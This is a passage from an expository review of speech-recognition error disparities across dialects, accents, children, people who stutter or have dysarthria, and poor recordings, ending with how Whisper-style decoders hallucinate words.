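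The average dialect density was 0.19 in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington and 0.047 in Rochester, and the error rates ranked the three places in the same order. Individual snippets with a higher density also tended to have a higher WER, and men's speech had a higher density than women's. These results link the errors to the dialect, but they can't separate the effect of sound from that of grammar, because the density measure counts both together. An average snippet contained 3.5 features of sound and only 0.5 of grammar.

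### From vocabulary to pronunciation

Koenecke and colleagues therefore looked for the cause by elimination, starting with vocabulary. A recogniser with a fixed word list cannot output a word that isn't on it. The companies keep their lists private, so the researchers collected every word that appeared in each system's transcripts. Google's transcripts contained 8,852 different words, which covered 98.7% of the words spoken by Black speakers and 98.6% of those spoken by white speakers. The other systems gave similar results, so missing words can't explain a gap of 16 percentage points.

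Next came the language model, which may know a word and still find it unlikely in its place. Perplexity measures how well a model $M$ predicts a text of $N$ words $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\log P_M(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. Lower values mean better predictions. The commercial language models were also private, so Koenecke and colleagues used three public ones. OpenAI's GPT-2 had an average perplexity of 45 on the Black speakers' transcripts and 55 on the white speakers', and the other two models also predicted the Black speakers' words better.

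The result was the opposite for particular constructions. Speakers of African American English can leave out a form of "be", as in "he a pastor". GPT-2's perplexity was 305 on this phrase and 67 on "he's a pastor". Its perplexity was 570 on "Where they from?" and 20 when "are" was included.

The two results are compatible because the average covers many sentences without such constructions, and because the Black speakers used fewer different words (5,651, against 6,280 for the white speakers). Koenecke and colleagues also calculated the perplexity of a model based only on how often each word occurs in a group's transcripts. It was 386 for Black speakers and 452 for white speakers, a difference of 15%, compared with 18% for GPT-2's averages. Most of the apparent advantage could come from a more repetitive choice of words, so the averages are weak evidence that the language models handled the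 dialect's grammar well.

The last step removed differences in wording. The researchers found 206 pairs of identical phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the". In each pair, one phrase was spoken by a Black person and the other by a white person of the same gender and about the same age.

| Recogniser | WER for Black speakers (%) | WER for white speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28 | 12 |
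| IBM | 21 | 10 |
| Amazon | 18 | 8 |
| Google | 17 | 11 |
| Microsoft | 13 | 7 |

The average is 19.4% for Black speakers and 9.6% for white speakers, still about twice as high. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the disparity arises mainly in the acoustic models, probably because their training data contained too little speech from Black people.

The matched phrases show that something in the audio is enough to produce a large gap, but they can't rule out an effect of grammar, because a phrase was included only if a white speaker had also said it word for word. That rule excludes nearly every sentence like "he a pastor". The absolute gap is smaller on the matched phrases, about 10 points instead of 16, but the difference doesn't measure the effect of grammar, since short phrases made of common words are easier to recognize whoever says them.

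The evidence points to how the speech sounded as the source of the errors, but it doesn't show which component of the software was at fault. Nobody outside the companies could test the acoustic model alone, and a recogniser's output always depends on both the sound and the language model's prior over words. Where a vowel was ambiguous, a better language model might still have found the right word.

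### Region and cassette tape

The comparison also leaves open what made the speech sound different. The Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, so regional accents could account for some of the gap. Interviewers also recorded the Princeville speakers on cassette in 2004 and everyone else digitally from 2014 to 2017. Koenecke and colleagues named both limitations and thought the mix of equipment was unlikely to affect their main results.

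For Princeville, the recording equipment seems to matter a great deal. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) ran Whisper on the Princeville cassettes and got a WER of 56%. On 316 utterances by Black residents of the town, taken from a documentary film with professional sound, the WER was 29%. The film-maker may have chosen people and passages that are easy to follow, and Whisper may have been trained on the film, which is on YouTube. But a difference of 27 points is hard to attribute to those things alone.

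Princeville's language also stands out. Li and colleagues trained small language models on the transcripts from each of the other CORAAL sites, and every one had its highest perplexity on the Princeville transcripts. Because Princeville has both poor recordings and distinctive wording, comparing it with other places can't separate their effects. Cassette recording doesn't explain all of the audit's results, however, because the Washington interviews that Koenecke and colleagues used were digital and still had a median error rate well above that of either Californian site.

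To address the regional objection, *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared speakers from one region, the Pacific Northwest. African American, white, Mexican American and Yakama (Native American) speakers read the same list of words, each in the sentence "write ___ today", so region, wording and recording conditions were about the same for everyone. The 2022 versions of four commercial recognisers had an average WER of 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for Mexican American speakers.

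This test isolates pronunciation better than the other studies here, but it is also one of the smallest. Each group had four speakers, so one who is hard to understand could noticeably shift the group's average. The results also varied by system. Error rates were 10 percentage points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers with Google's and Apple's systems and 2 points higher with Amazon's, while IBM's had a 21% error rate for both groups.

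Scott and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to vowels, such as pronouncing "caught" and "cot" differently or "pin" and "pen" alike. Their counts hardly support this. Of the 1,854 errors that Apple's recogniser made for African American speakers, only 13 coincided with any of the three features they tabulated. The white speakers also kept "caught" and "cot" apart nearly as often as the African American speakers did. The study is better evidence that pronunciation matters within a region than that these particular vowels cause the gap.

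### Which sounds cause errors

In *Uneven success*, an earlier study of the same region, Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew (2022) tried to attribute errors to a longer list of sounds. They used a transcription tool built on Microsoft's recogniser and coded its errors for 18 pronunciation features. These features accounted for about 20% of all errors, and the errors linked to them were more frequent for nonwhite than for white speakers.

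Wassink (2021) had presented preliminary figures in a talk with the same title. The 16 speakers talked freely, played word games and read a fable aloud. The transcripts had 1.6 errors per 100 words for White speakers, 3.6 for African American speakers, 6.3 for Yakama speakers and 6.6 for Mexican American speakers. Typical errors were "pen" transcribed as "pin", "cheat" as "sheet" and "medicine" as "Madison". About 70% of the errors occurred in free conversation, where people use more dialect features but also speak less carefully.

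A fixed list of known dialect features can explain 20% of the errors, which is enough to help an engineer decide what to record. The study did not code grammar, so the other 80% cannot be attributed to it. In the preliminary figures, that 80% included proper names, hesitations, words run together and a large group of other mispronounced or misheard sounds.

Li-Fang Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025) compared speech recognition for people from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania reading aloud. According to the Linguistic Society of America's announcement of a seminar on the study, *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), the recogniser identified the Tennessee speakers' vowels less accurately, and half of its errors with these speakers came from the Southern Vowel Shift. In this set of linked changes, the vowel of "ride", for example, loses its glide and sounds more like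 "rahd". Some Appalachian speakers also make this change in words such as "right", which most other Southerners do not.

Lai and colleagues used an older recogniser with a separate acoustic model. A spot check with a newer end-to-end system suggests that the errors persist. Lai has since looked at interviews with the same speakers. For those who described adjusting or suppressing their accent, the errors still came largely from shifted vowels, perhaps because people can choose different words more easily than they can change vowels they do not notice. If so, the common advice to speak more clearly to a machine won't help them much.

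Spontaneous speech lets speakers use dialect words and grammar, which reading tasks rarely do. In *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, Serditova and Tang (2026) used interviews with 83 people from the Newcastle area of north-east England to count several kinds of error side by side. They transcribed the interviews with Rev AI, a commercial recogniser that had done best of four systems in an earlier test on the same collection, with an average WER of 32%. Two phoneticians then compared its output with the human transcripts while listening to the audio, and classified 3,005 errors that they could trace to the dialect.

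| Kind of error | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 60.8 | "like" becomes "lake" |
| Vocabulary | 19.6 | local words such as "bairn" (child) |
| Replacement by a standard form | 9.8 | "me life" becomes "my life" |
| Grammar | 7.8 | forms such as "they've broke it" |

The remaining errors are a few misspellings and lost plural endings. Pronunciation errors are again the most common, and the examples closely match the local vowels. Many Newcastle speakers pronounce "like" almost as "lake", and others say "mind" with a vowel near that of "mean", which is what the recogniser wrote.

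The audio is harder to blame when the recogniser substitutes a standard form. One speaker said "telly" and the transcript had "television", which sounds quite different. The recogniser probably either relied on its prior or had learned from transcripts that someone had tidied up. If these substitutions count as errors of wording, such errors make up 37% of the total.

These percentages depend on the annotators' judgement. "Me" for "my" is both a pronunciation and a grammatical form, and the annotators left out every error they could not confidently link to the dialect. That exclusion also explains why Serditova and Tang's 61% is so much higher than Wassink and colleagues' American figure of 20%. The 61% is a share of the errors linked to the dialect, whereas the 20% is a share of all errors, including those that any speaker might get.

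### Habitual "be"

Grammatical errors may be a small share of the total either because recognisers handle the grammar easily or because the relevant constructions are rare. A study of habitual "be" in African American English suggests that rarity is the better explanation. "I be in my office by 7:30" means the speaker is usually there by then. This "be" sounds the same as the one in "I'll be in my office by 7:30", so a recogniser must rely mostly on the surrounding words and its prior.

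Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, searched more than 100 hours of CORAAL interviews and found 376 habitual and 2,974 other uses of "be" by Black speakers. They tested Google's commercial recogniser and the open recogniser DeepSpeech. Each system transcribed the clips twice, once as a single utterance between pauses and once as the speaker's whole turn. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the systems transcribed "be" correctly.

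| | Google, utterance | Google, whole turn | DeepSpeech, utterance | DeepSpeech, whole turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other "be" | 71.6 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 49.3 |
| Habitual "be" | 32.7 | 28.5 | 8.0 | 14.9 |

The longer context improved Google's accuracy on other uses of "be" by 5 points but lowered it on habitual "be" by 4. More context should help a model that has learned the construction, but it may only increase another model's confidence that the speaker said something else. One would expect this pattern from a strong prior for standard grammar, although DeepSpeech improved on both uses.

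Errors also spread to neighbouring words. In single utterances, Google's WER for the words before "be" was 37% around ordinary uses and 55% around habitual ones, and for the words after it, 35% and 48%. Once a recogniser has written the wrong word, its prior for the next word is based on the wrong context.

All the speakers are Black and all the recordings come from the same collection, so race, region and equipment are less plausible explanations for the difference than they would be in a comparison between groups. Martin and Tang also controlled statistically for noise, speaking rate, the amount of context, errors in the surrounding words and differences between speakers, and habitual "be" remained significantly harder for both systems. They did not control for how densely an utterance uses other features of the dialect. People probably say habitual "be" when they are speaking most informally,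 which may also be when their pronunciation differs most from the training data. The scoring adds to the problem, because a transcribed "be" counted as correct only if its grammatical role was also right, and that often depends on the words around it. The study is strong evidence that grammar matters, but it probably overstates how much of the difference is due to grammar alone.

It also fits the audit's finding that most of the overall gap comes from sound. The speakers used habitual "be" fewer than four times per hour of recording, so a recogniser could get every instance wrong and its WER would barely change. But each error can turn a statement about someone's habits into a statement about the future.

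### New words in the same voice

The audit compared different voices saying the same phrases. Raissi and colleagues instead held the voice fixed and changed the words, using synthetic test sets whose biomedical sentences had roughly doubled the WER of the best older-style recogniser and nearly tripled that of an encoder-decoder. The value of this design depends on whether synthetic speech is as easy to recognise as real speech. To check, they first synthesised ordinary audiobook sentences and adjusted how much the voice varied until the recognisers made about as many errors as on real recordings. The remaining differences were at most about 0.3 points, and the mix of substitutions, deletions and insertions was similar.

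A second test used the rules and card texts of the trading card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A simple language model trained on audiobook text had a perplexity of 146 on its own kind of text, 1,508 on the biomedical text and 1,048 on the card texts, which makes the card texts nearly as strange as the biomedical ones by this measure. But when the recognisers used a language model trained on card texts, the best older-style system had a WER of 4.3% on them, slightly better than its 4.6% on audiobook sentences. The encoder-decoder had a WER of 4.9% on the card texts, up from 4.3% on audiobook sentences.

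Unfamiliar wording therefore did little harm once a language model had learned it and the text was predictable. The neural language model for the card game had a perplexity of 21 on its own subject, compared with 165 for the medical model. Dialect grammar is also regular, so training a language model on dialect text might fix many of the errors it causes, but nobody has tested this with the same design. It would require a large amount of text written the way people speak, and most writing is in the standard language.

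Text also seems to help less if a recogniser already has a strong prior of its own. On one test set, replacing the simple medical language model with a better neural one lowered the WER of the best older-style system from 10.7% to 8.5%. The same change lowered WER only from 16.9% to 15.6% for a transducer that outputs word fragments and conditions on all its previous output.

The design rules out accents, microphones and background noise as causes, which no study of real speakers can do completely. But the prior may not be the whole cause. The encoder-decoder also writes in fragments, and it needed 1.6 per word for medical text compared with 1.1 for audiobooks, so it had to get more fragments right for each medical word. A synthesiser trained on audiobooks may also pronounce rare medical terms less clearly. The experiment included no dialect speakers, so it shows how a change of wording can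 affect a recogniser, but not how much wording contributes to the gap between Black and white speakers.

### Accent gaps since 2021

Most of the systems in these studies are several years old, and overall error rates have fallen considerably since then. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the gaps between accents have also shrunk. It tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each set, it compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average WER.

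The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. It declined significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets, and in one of these it widened again with each of the most recent releases. Some new systems were much worse than their predecessors for particular accents. Meta's MMS, built to cover more than 1,000 languages, had a WER 65 points higher than an earlier version of Whisper on one set of short sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. The increase for American speakers was far smaller.

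The study refutes the simple expectation that each new generation of recognisers will treat accents more equally than the last, but it doesn't prove that progress has stopped. With only sixteen models, a statistical test has little power to detect a gradual decline in the gap between accents, and a list ordered by release date mixes systems with very different aims. Choosing the worst accent after seeing the results also makes the average gap look larger than it would for an accent chosen beforehand.

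Metzger and colleagues found a gap of about 10 points on scripted sentences and 20 points on unscripted speech, even in some of the newest systems. Everyone reads the same words from a script, so the 10-point gap must come from how the speech sounds. The additional 10 points on unscripted speech could come from wording, but people also pronounce words less carefully when they aren't reading, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

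## Children, speech disorders and poor recordings

Two people can say the same words in the same dialect and still give a recogniser very different audio. Age and speech disorders change how people produce words, and rooms, microphones and telephone lines then change the sound.

### Children's voices

The vibration of the vocal folds sets the pitch of a voice, and the vocal tract above them strengthens certain frequencies, the formants, as *Speaker effects in language comprehension* (2024) explains. Listeners tell vowels apart largely by their formants. In a rough model, the vocal tract is a tube of length $L$, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips, with resonances at

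$$F_n = \frac{(2n-1)\,c}{4L}$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound, about 350 metres per second in warm air. An adult's tract of 17.5 centimetres gives 500 and 1,500 hertz for the first two formants. A child's tract of 12 centimetres gives about 730 and 2,190 hertz, or 46% more, so a recogniser trained on adults may match a child's vowel to the wrong adult vowel. High pitch also makes the formants harder to locate, because a vowel has energy mainly at multiples of its pitch. A voice at 100 hertz has ten such multiples up to 1,000 hertz, and a voice at 300 hertz has only three.

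Children's speech is also less consistent than adults'. Pitch control settles only around age 8, and formants reach adult values around 15, according to *End-to-end acoustic modelling for phone recognition of young readers* (2021). Young children also swap, drop and replace sounds. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* lists "tup" for "cup", "nana" for "banana" and "pasketti" for "spaghetti". The language prior may recover the intended word in a full sentence, but it helps little when a child says only "tup".

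In June 2025, DrivenData, which runs data-science competitions, tested Whisper and a version of it adapted to children. Their error rates ranged from 40% to 76% on three collections of speech from children under 6, compared with 6% to 7% for leading recognisers on adult benchmarks at the time. In 2026 the company released a model trained on children's speech, with a word error rate of 31% at ages 3 and 4, 11% at ages 5 to 7, 10% at ages 8 to 11 and 5% from age 12. The 2025 and 2026 results come from different test recordings, and those for the oldest group are unusual recordings of individual speech sounds, but the youngest children clearly remain the hardest to transcribe.

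General models still have trouble with children's speech, too. *TICL* (2025) reports error rates of 13% to 20% for Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal on four collections of children's speech. In *PEDBench* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly identified 75% of the individual speech sounds in real recordings of children and 90% in acted speech by adults.

Other things besides age change from one school grade to the next. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen, 2025) tested recognisers on about 1,000 children reading prompts aloud, from kindergarten (age 5 or 6) to grade 10 (age 15 or 16). The table gives the WER in percent for some grades.

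| | Kindergarten | Grade 1 | Grade 3 | Grade 5 | Grade 6 | Grade 8 | Grade 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 66.8 | 42.4 | 30.4 | 22.3 | 64.6 | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Whisper | 84.6 | 37.5 | 23.1 | 18.7 | 30.3 | 22.0 | 22.4 |

The jump at grade 6 comes mostly from a change in the prompts rather than from the children's voices. Children up to grade 5 read one set of prompts, and those from grade 6 read another made up mostly of single words, which give a recogniser no context. A reader unaware of this might conclude from the wav2vec figures that eleven-year-olds are almost as hard to transcribe as five-year-olds.

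Singh and colleagues then estimated each factor's effect, starting from a diagram of assumed causes. The number of words in a recording and the child's age had the largest effects, followed by background noise and pronunciation, while gender had little effect. In the diagram, age and the number of words are unrelated, but the older children read shorter prompts, so the analysis may not fully separate the two.

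### Stuttering

About 1% of people stutter. They may repeat sounds or words, draw sounds out, or have blocks, in which speech stops for a moment. The pauses and repetitions cause problems in different parts of a voice assistant.

While someone speaks, an end-of-speech detector estimates the probability that the person has finished. The assistant stops listening once this probability passes a threshold. Raising the threshold cuts off fewer people who pause but makes everyone wait longer for a response.

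*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang et al., 2023) surveyed 61 people who stutter and tested Apple's speech system on recordings from 91. Of the 59 respondents who had used voice assistants, 61% gave interruptions as a reason for not using them more, and 58% said the assistants did not understand them well enough. One respondent said of the interruptions, "It creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse." Perfect recognition would not remove every obstacle, since 37% did not want others to hear them talking to an assistant and 22% found speaking too much physical effort.

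Apple had set its detector's threshold to cut off 3% of utterances from the general population. The detector cut off an average of 23.8% of utterances from 41 people with moderate or severe stuttering, and more than half from seven of them. The rate was higher for people who had more blocks. Lea and colleagues then chose new thresholds using recordings from the other 50 people and tested them on these 41.

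| Threshold set for | Utterances cut off (%) | Median wait after speech (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8 | 0.45 |
| Mild stuttering | 4.9 | 1.67 |
| Moderate stuttering | 2.5 | 2.19 |
| Severe stuttering | 0.8 | 3.10 |

The moderate setting meets the original target of 3%, but makes the user wait about 1.7 seconds longer for every reply. Since people who rarely pause may find the delay annoying, the researchers suggest letting users choose a setting. Some phones avoid the problem by letting the user hold down a button while speaking. All 27 respondents whose device had this function rated it at least "useful".

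Repetitions mainly cause errors in the transcript. The average WER was 4.8% for people with mild stuttering, 13.6% for moderate and 49.2% for severe. Among the 41 people in the second group, 81% of the errors were inserted words, often because the recogniser transcribed a repeated syllable, such as the "be" in "be-be-become", as a separate word. People who repeated parts of words more often tended to have higher error rates (a rank correlation of 0.85), while blocks had no significant relation to WER.

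Apple's recogniser had separate acoustic and language models, so the researchers could change how the decoder combined them without retraining either. A decoder of this kind typically looks for the word sequence with the highest value of

$$\log P(X \mid W) + \lambda \log P(W) - \beta\,|W|$$

where $|W|$ is the number of words, $\lambda$ the weight of the language prior and $\beta$ a penalty for each word. The researchers increased the weight of the prior and the penalty for inserted words, again using the first 50 speakers. This lowered the WER for the other 41 from 25.4% to 12.4%. A further step deleted fillers and unlikely repetitions from the finished text, which brought it to 9.9%. The share of commands that the assistant misinterpreted fell from 10.4% to 5.4%.

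General improvements to Apple's recogniser had reduced errors more slowly. Lea and colleagues ran archived versions on all 91 speakers and found that the word error rate fell from 29.5% with the 2017 version to 19.9% with the 2022 version, a reduction of a third in about five years. Retuning and clean-up removed 61% of the errors, but were tested on a group with more pronounced stuttering.

Part of this gain depends on what counts as correct. The reference transcripts contained the words that annotators thought the speaker intended, so a recogniser that accurately transcribed "I I I want" was scored as making two errors. This is another case of concept shift, because a message to a friend should probably omit the repetitions, but a speech therapist may need them.

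The retuned system might also do less well outside the test. Most recordings were short, predictable commands, and a stronger prior could replace unusual names with common words. The clean-up step could turn "so so happy" into "so happy". Nobody in the study used the improved system live. A plain encoder-decoder such as Whisper can't be retuned this way because it has no separate language model to reweight.

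### Dysarthria and aphasia

Dysarthria is impaired control of the speech muscles, for example from cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or a brain injury. According to Lea and colleagues, some people with Parkinson's disease fall silent unpredictably, people with another form of dysarthria distort their vowels, and speech may deteriorate over time in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Aphasia, an impairment of language after brain damage, can slow a person's search for words without affecting pronunciation. Lengthening the silence a system allows before it stops listening may help people who pause, but it doesn't help the system recognize distorted vowels.

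An average over such a group describes few of its members. Among speakers with severe stuttering, the mean WER was 49.2%, but the standard deviation was also 49.2 points, and 27% of the speakers had a WER below 10%. With 22 speakers, the standard error of the mean is $49.2/\sqrt{22}$, or about 10 points, so another sample of the same size could easily average 40% or 60%. Someone deciding whether to buy a dictation program learns more from the share of speakers for whom it works than from the mean.

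Research on dysarthria has even fewer speakers. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (2025) uses TORGO, a collection with eight dysarthric speakers and about 132 minutes of audio after preparation. Clinicians had assessed the speakers on 28 aspects of speech, from breathing to tongue movement, so the collection has more assessed aspects than speakers. *Bridging ASR and LLMs for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) describes UA-Speech, another standard collection, which has 16 dysarthric speakers at four levels of intelligibility, an average of four per level. Two people at the same level may also be hard to understand for different reasons.

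Broad labels such as age group can also hide differences in error rates among children. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) examined recordings of autism assessments. Error rates were higher for children with more severe autism-related behaviour, both below and above the age of 8, and were similar between the two age groups at the same severity.

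### Noise, rooms, distance and telephones

A simple model of a recording is

$$y(t) = \int h(\tau)\,x(t-\tau)\,d\tau + n(t)$$

where $x$ is the speech as it leaves the mouth, $h$ describes the room's echoes and $n$ is noise. Noise adds energy of its own, which first covers quiet sounds such as "f". Reverberation adds delayed copies of the speech, so that the end of one sound overlaps the start of the next. Distance makes both worse. In open space, each doubling of the distance to the microphone lowers the speech that arrives directly by about 6 decibels, while the echoes and the noise in a room stay roughly as loud as before.

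Traditional telephone lines transmit only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, which removes much of what distinguishes "s" from "f". Speech codecs then discard more detail to compress the signal. *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio* (2025) found that codecs lower the quality of women's voices more than men's. For Opus, a common internet codec, the gap was 0.8 standard deviations at 6 kilobits per second. The study found no bias by age, dialect region or race. However, it scored sound quality automatically and did not measure how many extra words a recogniser would get wrong.

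*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) systematically tests models on poor recordings. It has 114 scenarios, most of which add noise, echo, filtering or other effects to clean recordings. It also includes recordings of real dinner parties and meetings, made with microphones both close to the speakers and farther away. Its score is the rise in WER compared with clean speech, in percentage points, divided by an estimate of how much the sound quality fell. The table gives this score for four English models, and lower is better. The first column is ordinary WER.

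| Model | Clean speech, WER (%) | Environmental noise | Echo and room acoustics | Conversation, near microphone | Conversation, distant microphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet (transducer) | 5.9 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 39.8 | 48.3 |
| Canary | 6.0 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 36.7 | 45.7 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 34.9 | 40.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7 | 19.0 | 37.3 | 79.9 | 77.3 |

NVIDIA's Canary led the Open ASR Leaderboard at the time but came fifth in average robustness, excluding deliberate attacks. Whisper was tenth on the leaderboard but first in robustness, mainly because room acoustics and special effects harmed it much less. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training data included music, films and varied rooms. Because the scores are divided by sound quality, they are better for comparing models within a column than for comparing conditions. The conversations also differ from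 audiobooks in wording and speaking style, so poor sound is not the only reason for the high scores in the last two columns.

People speak differently when they have to talk over noise, and adding noise to a clean recording doesn't reproduce this. Derrida, Duroselle and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Acoustic Domain Shift in Spoken Language Identification*, which tests how well models recognise the language someone is speaking. An existing model was 96% accurate on clean recordings, 84% with one collection of everyday noise added and 71% on recordings compressed with an old low-bit-rate speech codec. Further training on several other distortions raised accuracy in everyday noise to 89% but left it at about 70% for the codec, so a model that gets better at handling one distortion won't necessarily get better at handling another.

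Training a model on noisy recordings may even raise its error rate on unfamiliar speakers. Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models*, trained small models to recognise single spoken commands. With noise in the training data, the lowest error rate on a test with unfamiliar noise fell from 12.5% to 6.1%, but the lowest error rate on clean recordings from a different collection of speakers rose from 2.8% to 5.4%.

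Real recordings of children combine these problems with young voices. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reviews an earlier system that had a word error rate of 57.8% in preschool classrooms and a newer one that had 18% for children aged 3 to 5 and 12% for adults. The newer result is based on only 877 utterances from children, and the review still lists distant speech and background noise as major difficulties.

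In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a use for recognisers even when many transcripts are unreliable. They compared transcripts of Dutch children reading aloud with the text the children were given, and accepted only close matches as correctly read. At least 98.3% of the accepted utterances were correct, but the method accepted only 42% of the utterances in one collection and 18% in another. The gap may reflect reading mistakes as well as recording quality.

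### When the recording identifies the group

If one group's recordings are consistently worse, a model can learn to identify the group by recording quality. Lin and colleagues warn that data from marginalised groups more often come from echoing rooms and cheap equipment, which can make the recording channel a proxy for race or income. The Princeville cassettes in the audit of American recognisers created a similar problem, because the place where speakers used dialect features most often also had the oldest equipment.

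Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022) provide the clearest demonstration in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*. They trained diagnostic classifiers to tell dysarthric speakers from others, using either the parts of a recording with speech or the parts without. On UA-Speech, one standard classifier was right for 81% of speakers using the parts with speech and 100% using the parts without. Most of the other classifiers did as well or better without speech. The estimated speech-to-noise ratio was 11 decibels lower for the dysarthric speakers, meaning their recordings had about 13 times as much noise relative to speech.

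Differences in equipment or rooms are the most likely explanation, but perhaps not the whole one. Quieter speakers also have a lower ratio of speech to noise in the same room. Schu and colleagues also used a speech recogniser to locate the gaps, which may have left fragments of dysarthric speech in them. Whatever the explanation, a higher WER for the dysarthric speakers in these collections is partly a result of noisier audio, not only of their speech.

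### Speech that never reaches the recogniser

Most of the error rates so far come from clips already cut to contain one person's complete utterance. A product has to find the speech, decide where it ends and, in a conversation, work out who is talking. Lin and colleagues point out that these steps can put a speaker at a disadvantage even if the system would have recognised every word. People with dementia, for example, may pause mid-sentence to plan the rest, and the assistant treats the pause as the end of the utterance.

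Suppose only a share $c$ of a person's words reaches the recogniser, and count the lost words as deletions. The WER for everything the person said is then

$$\text{WER}_{\text{full}} = (1-c) + c \cdot \text{WER}_{\text{clip}}$$

If two speakers both have a WER of 5% on complete clips, but the system captures 99% of the first speaker's words and 80% of the second's, their full error rates are 6% and 24%. Even the 9.9% that Lea and colleagues achieved covers only errors on complete clips, because they tested the recogniser and the end-of-speech detector separately.

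Some systems fail before the user can give a command. In the survey of people who stutter, 41% said wake words such as "Hey Siri" worked for them only sometimes, rarely or never. Other systems receive the audio but return nothing, as a model built to transcribe the sounds of young children did for 42% of the adult recordings in *PEDBench*. An average over the remaining clips would not show this.

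Conversations also require diarization, which means labelling who spoke when. *ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in its tests of children's speech because researchers and clinicians often record a child together with an adult. If a parent asks "Did you sleep well?" and the system assigns the child's "no" to the parent, the mistake does not affect an ordinary WER, but the child's answer is missing from the child's record.

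## Words that were never spoken

A transcript can also contain words that nobody said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a recording in which someone retelling a fairy tale says "Cinderella danced with the prince and" and trails off. Whisper transcribed these words correctly but added "Thank you for watching!" No sound in the recording resembles that phrase, which comes from the way a decoder generates text.

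### How a decoder continues without audio

An encoder-decoder chooses each piece $c_i$ of a transcript on the basis of the encoder's output $H$ and the text so far. Bayes' rule separates the two influences:

$$P(c_i \mid c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}, H) \propto P(c_i \mid c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})\; P(H \mid c_1, \dots, c_i)$$

The first factor is the language prior, and the second measures how well the audio fits the text once $c_i$ is added. A real decoder computes only the left side, but the split helps explain what happens when the audio is weak. While the speaker is saying "prince", the audio fits that word far better than any other, so the second factor determines the next word. During the pause after "and", the audio fits every continuation about equally well, so the prior determines it instead.

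The decoder can also stop by writing a marker that ends the transcript, but only if the marker is more probable than any other continuation, and few training transcripts end with "and". Suppose the decoder writes "Thank" instead. That word is now part of the text so far, which makes "you" very likely, and "Thank you" makes "for watching" likely. The decoder never goes back to delete any of these invented words. This phrase probably comes from subtitles. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* links it to YouTube content in Whisper's training data.

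Loops arise in a similar way. Once a phrase has occurred two or three times in a row, the prior tends to favour another repetition. Many systems use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable piece. Unless the audio favours something else, such a system can repeat the phrase until it reaches its length limit.

Experiments suggest that both Whisper's encoder and its decoder contribute to hallucinations. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that the encoder's activity contains signs of a coming hallucination, which become clearer in the deeper layers. When they altered this activity, Whisper large-v3 produced text for 27% of recordings without speech, down from 87%. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that such hallucinations fell by more than 80% after retraining some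 of the decoder's attention heads, which determine what earlier information the decoder uses.

### Garbled letters and fluent inventions

A CTC system is less prone to such chains, because its earlier letters don't influence the later ones. During a pause, most of the encoder's vectors should produce the blank symbol, and the number of vectors limits the length of the output. When the audio is poor, a typical error is a string of letters that resembles the sound but isn't a word. Readers can usually recognise this as a mistake, whereas fluent invented text may look like the rest of the transcript.

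Ginjala and colleagues sort inserted words into three types. In a loop, the decoder repeats itself, as when Whisper large-v3 output "the 1st day of the 1st day of" over and over for a sentence about an officer named Boyd. Completions add small grammatical words. Canary-Qwen, for example, transcribed "in korea carnations" as "in korea the carnations". Invented content changes the meaning, as when Whisper transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". The two phrases sound partly alike, so the audio still had some influence.

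Recordings without speech make hallucination easy to measure, because the correct transcript is empty. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the output often consisted of repeated acknowledgements, subtitle phrases or imitations of animal sounds, and the rate varied with the length of the recording. Aparin and colleagues measured a rate of 87% for the same model, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of test sounds.

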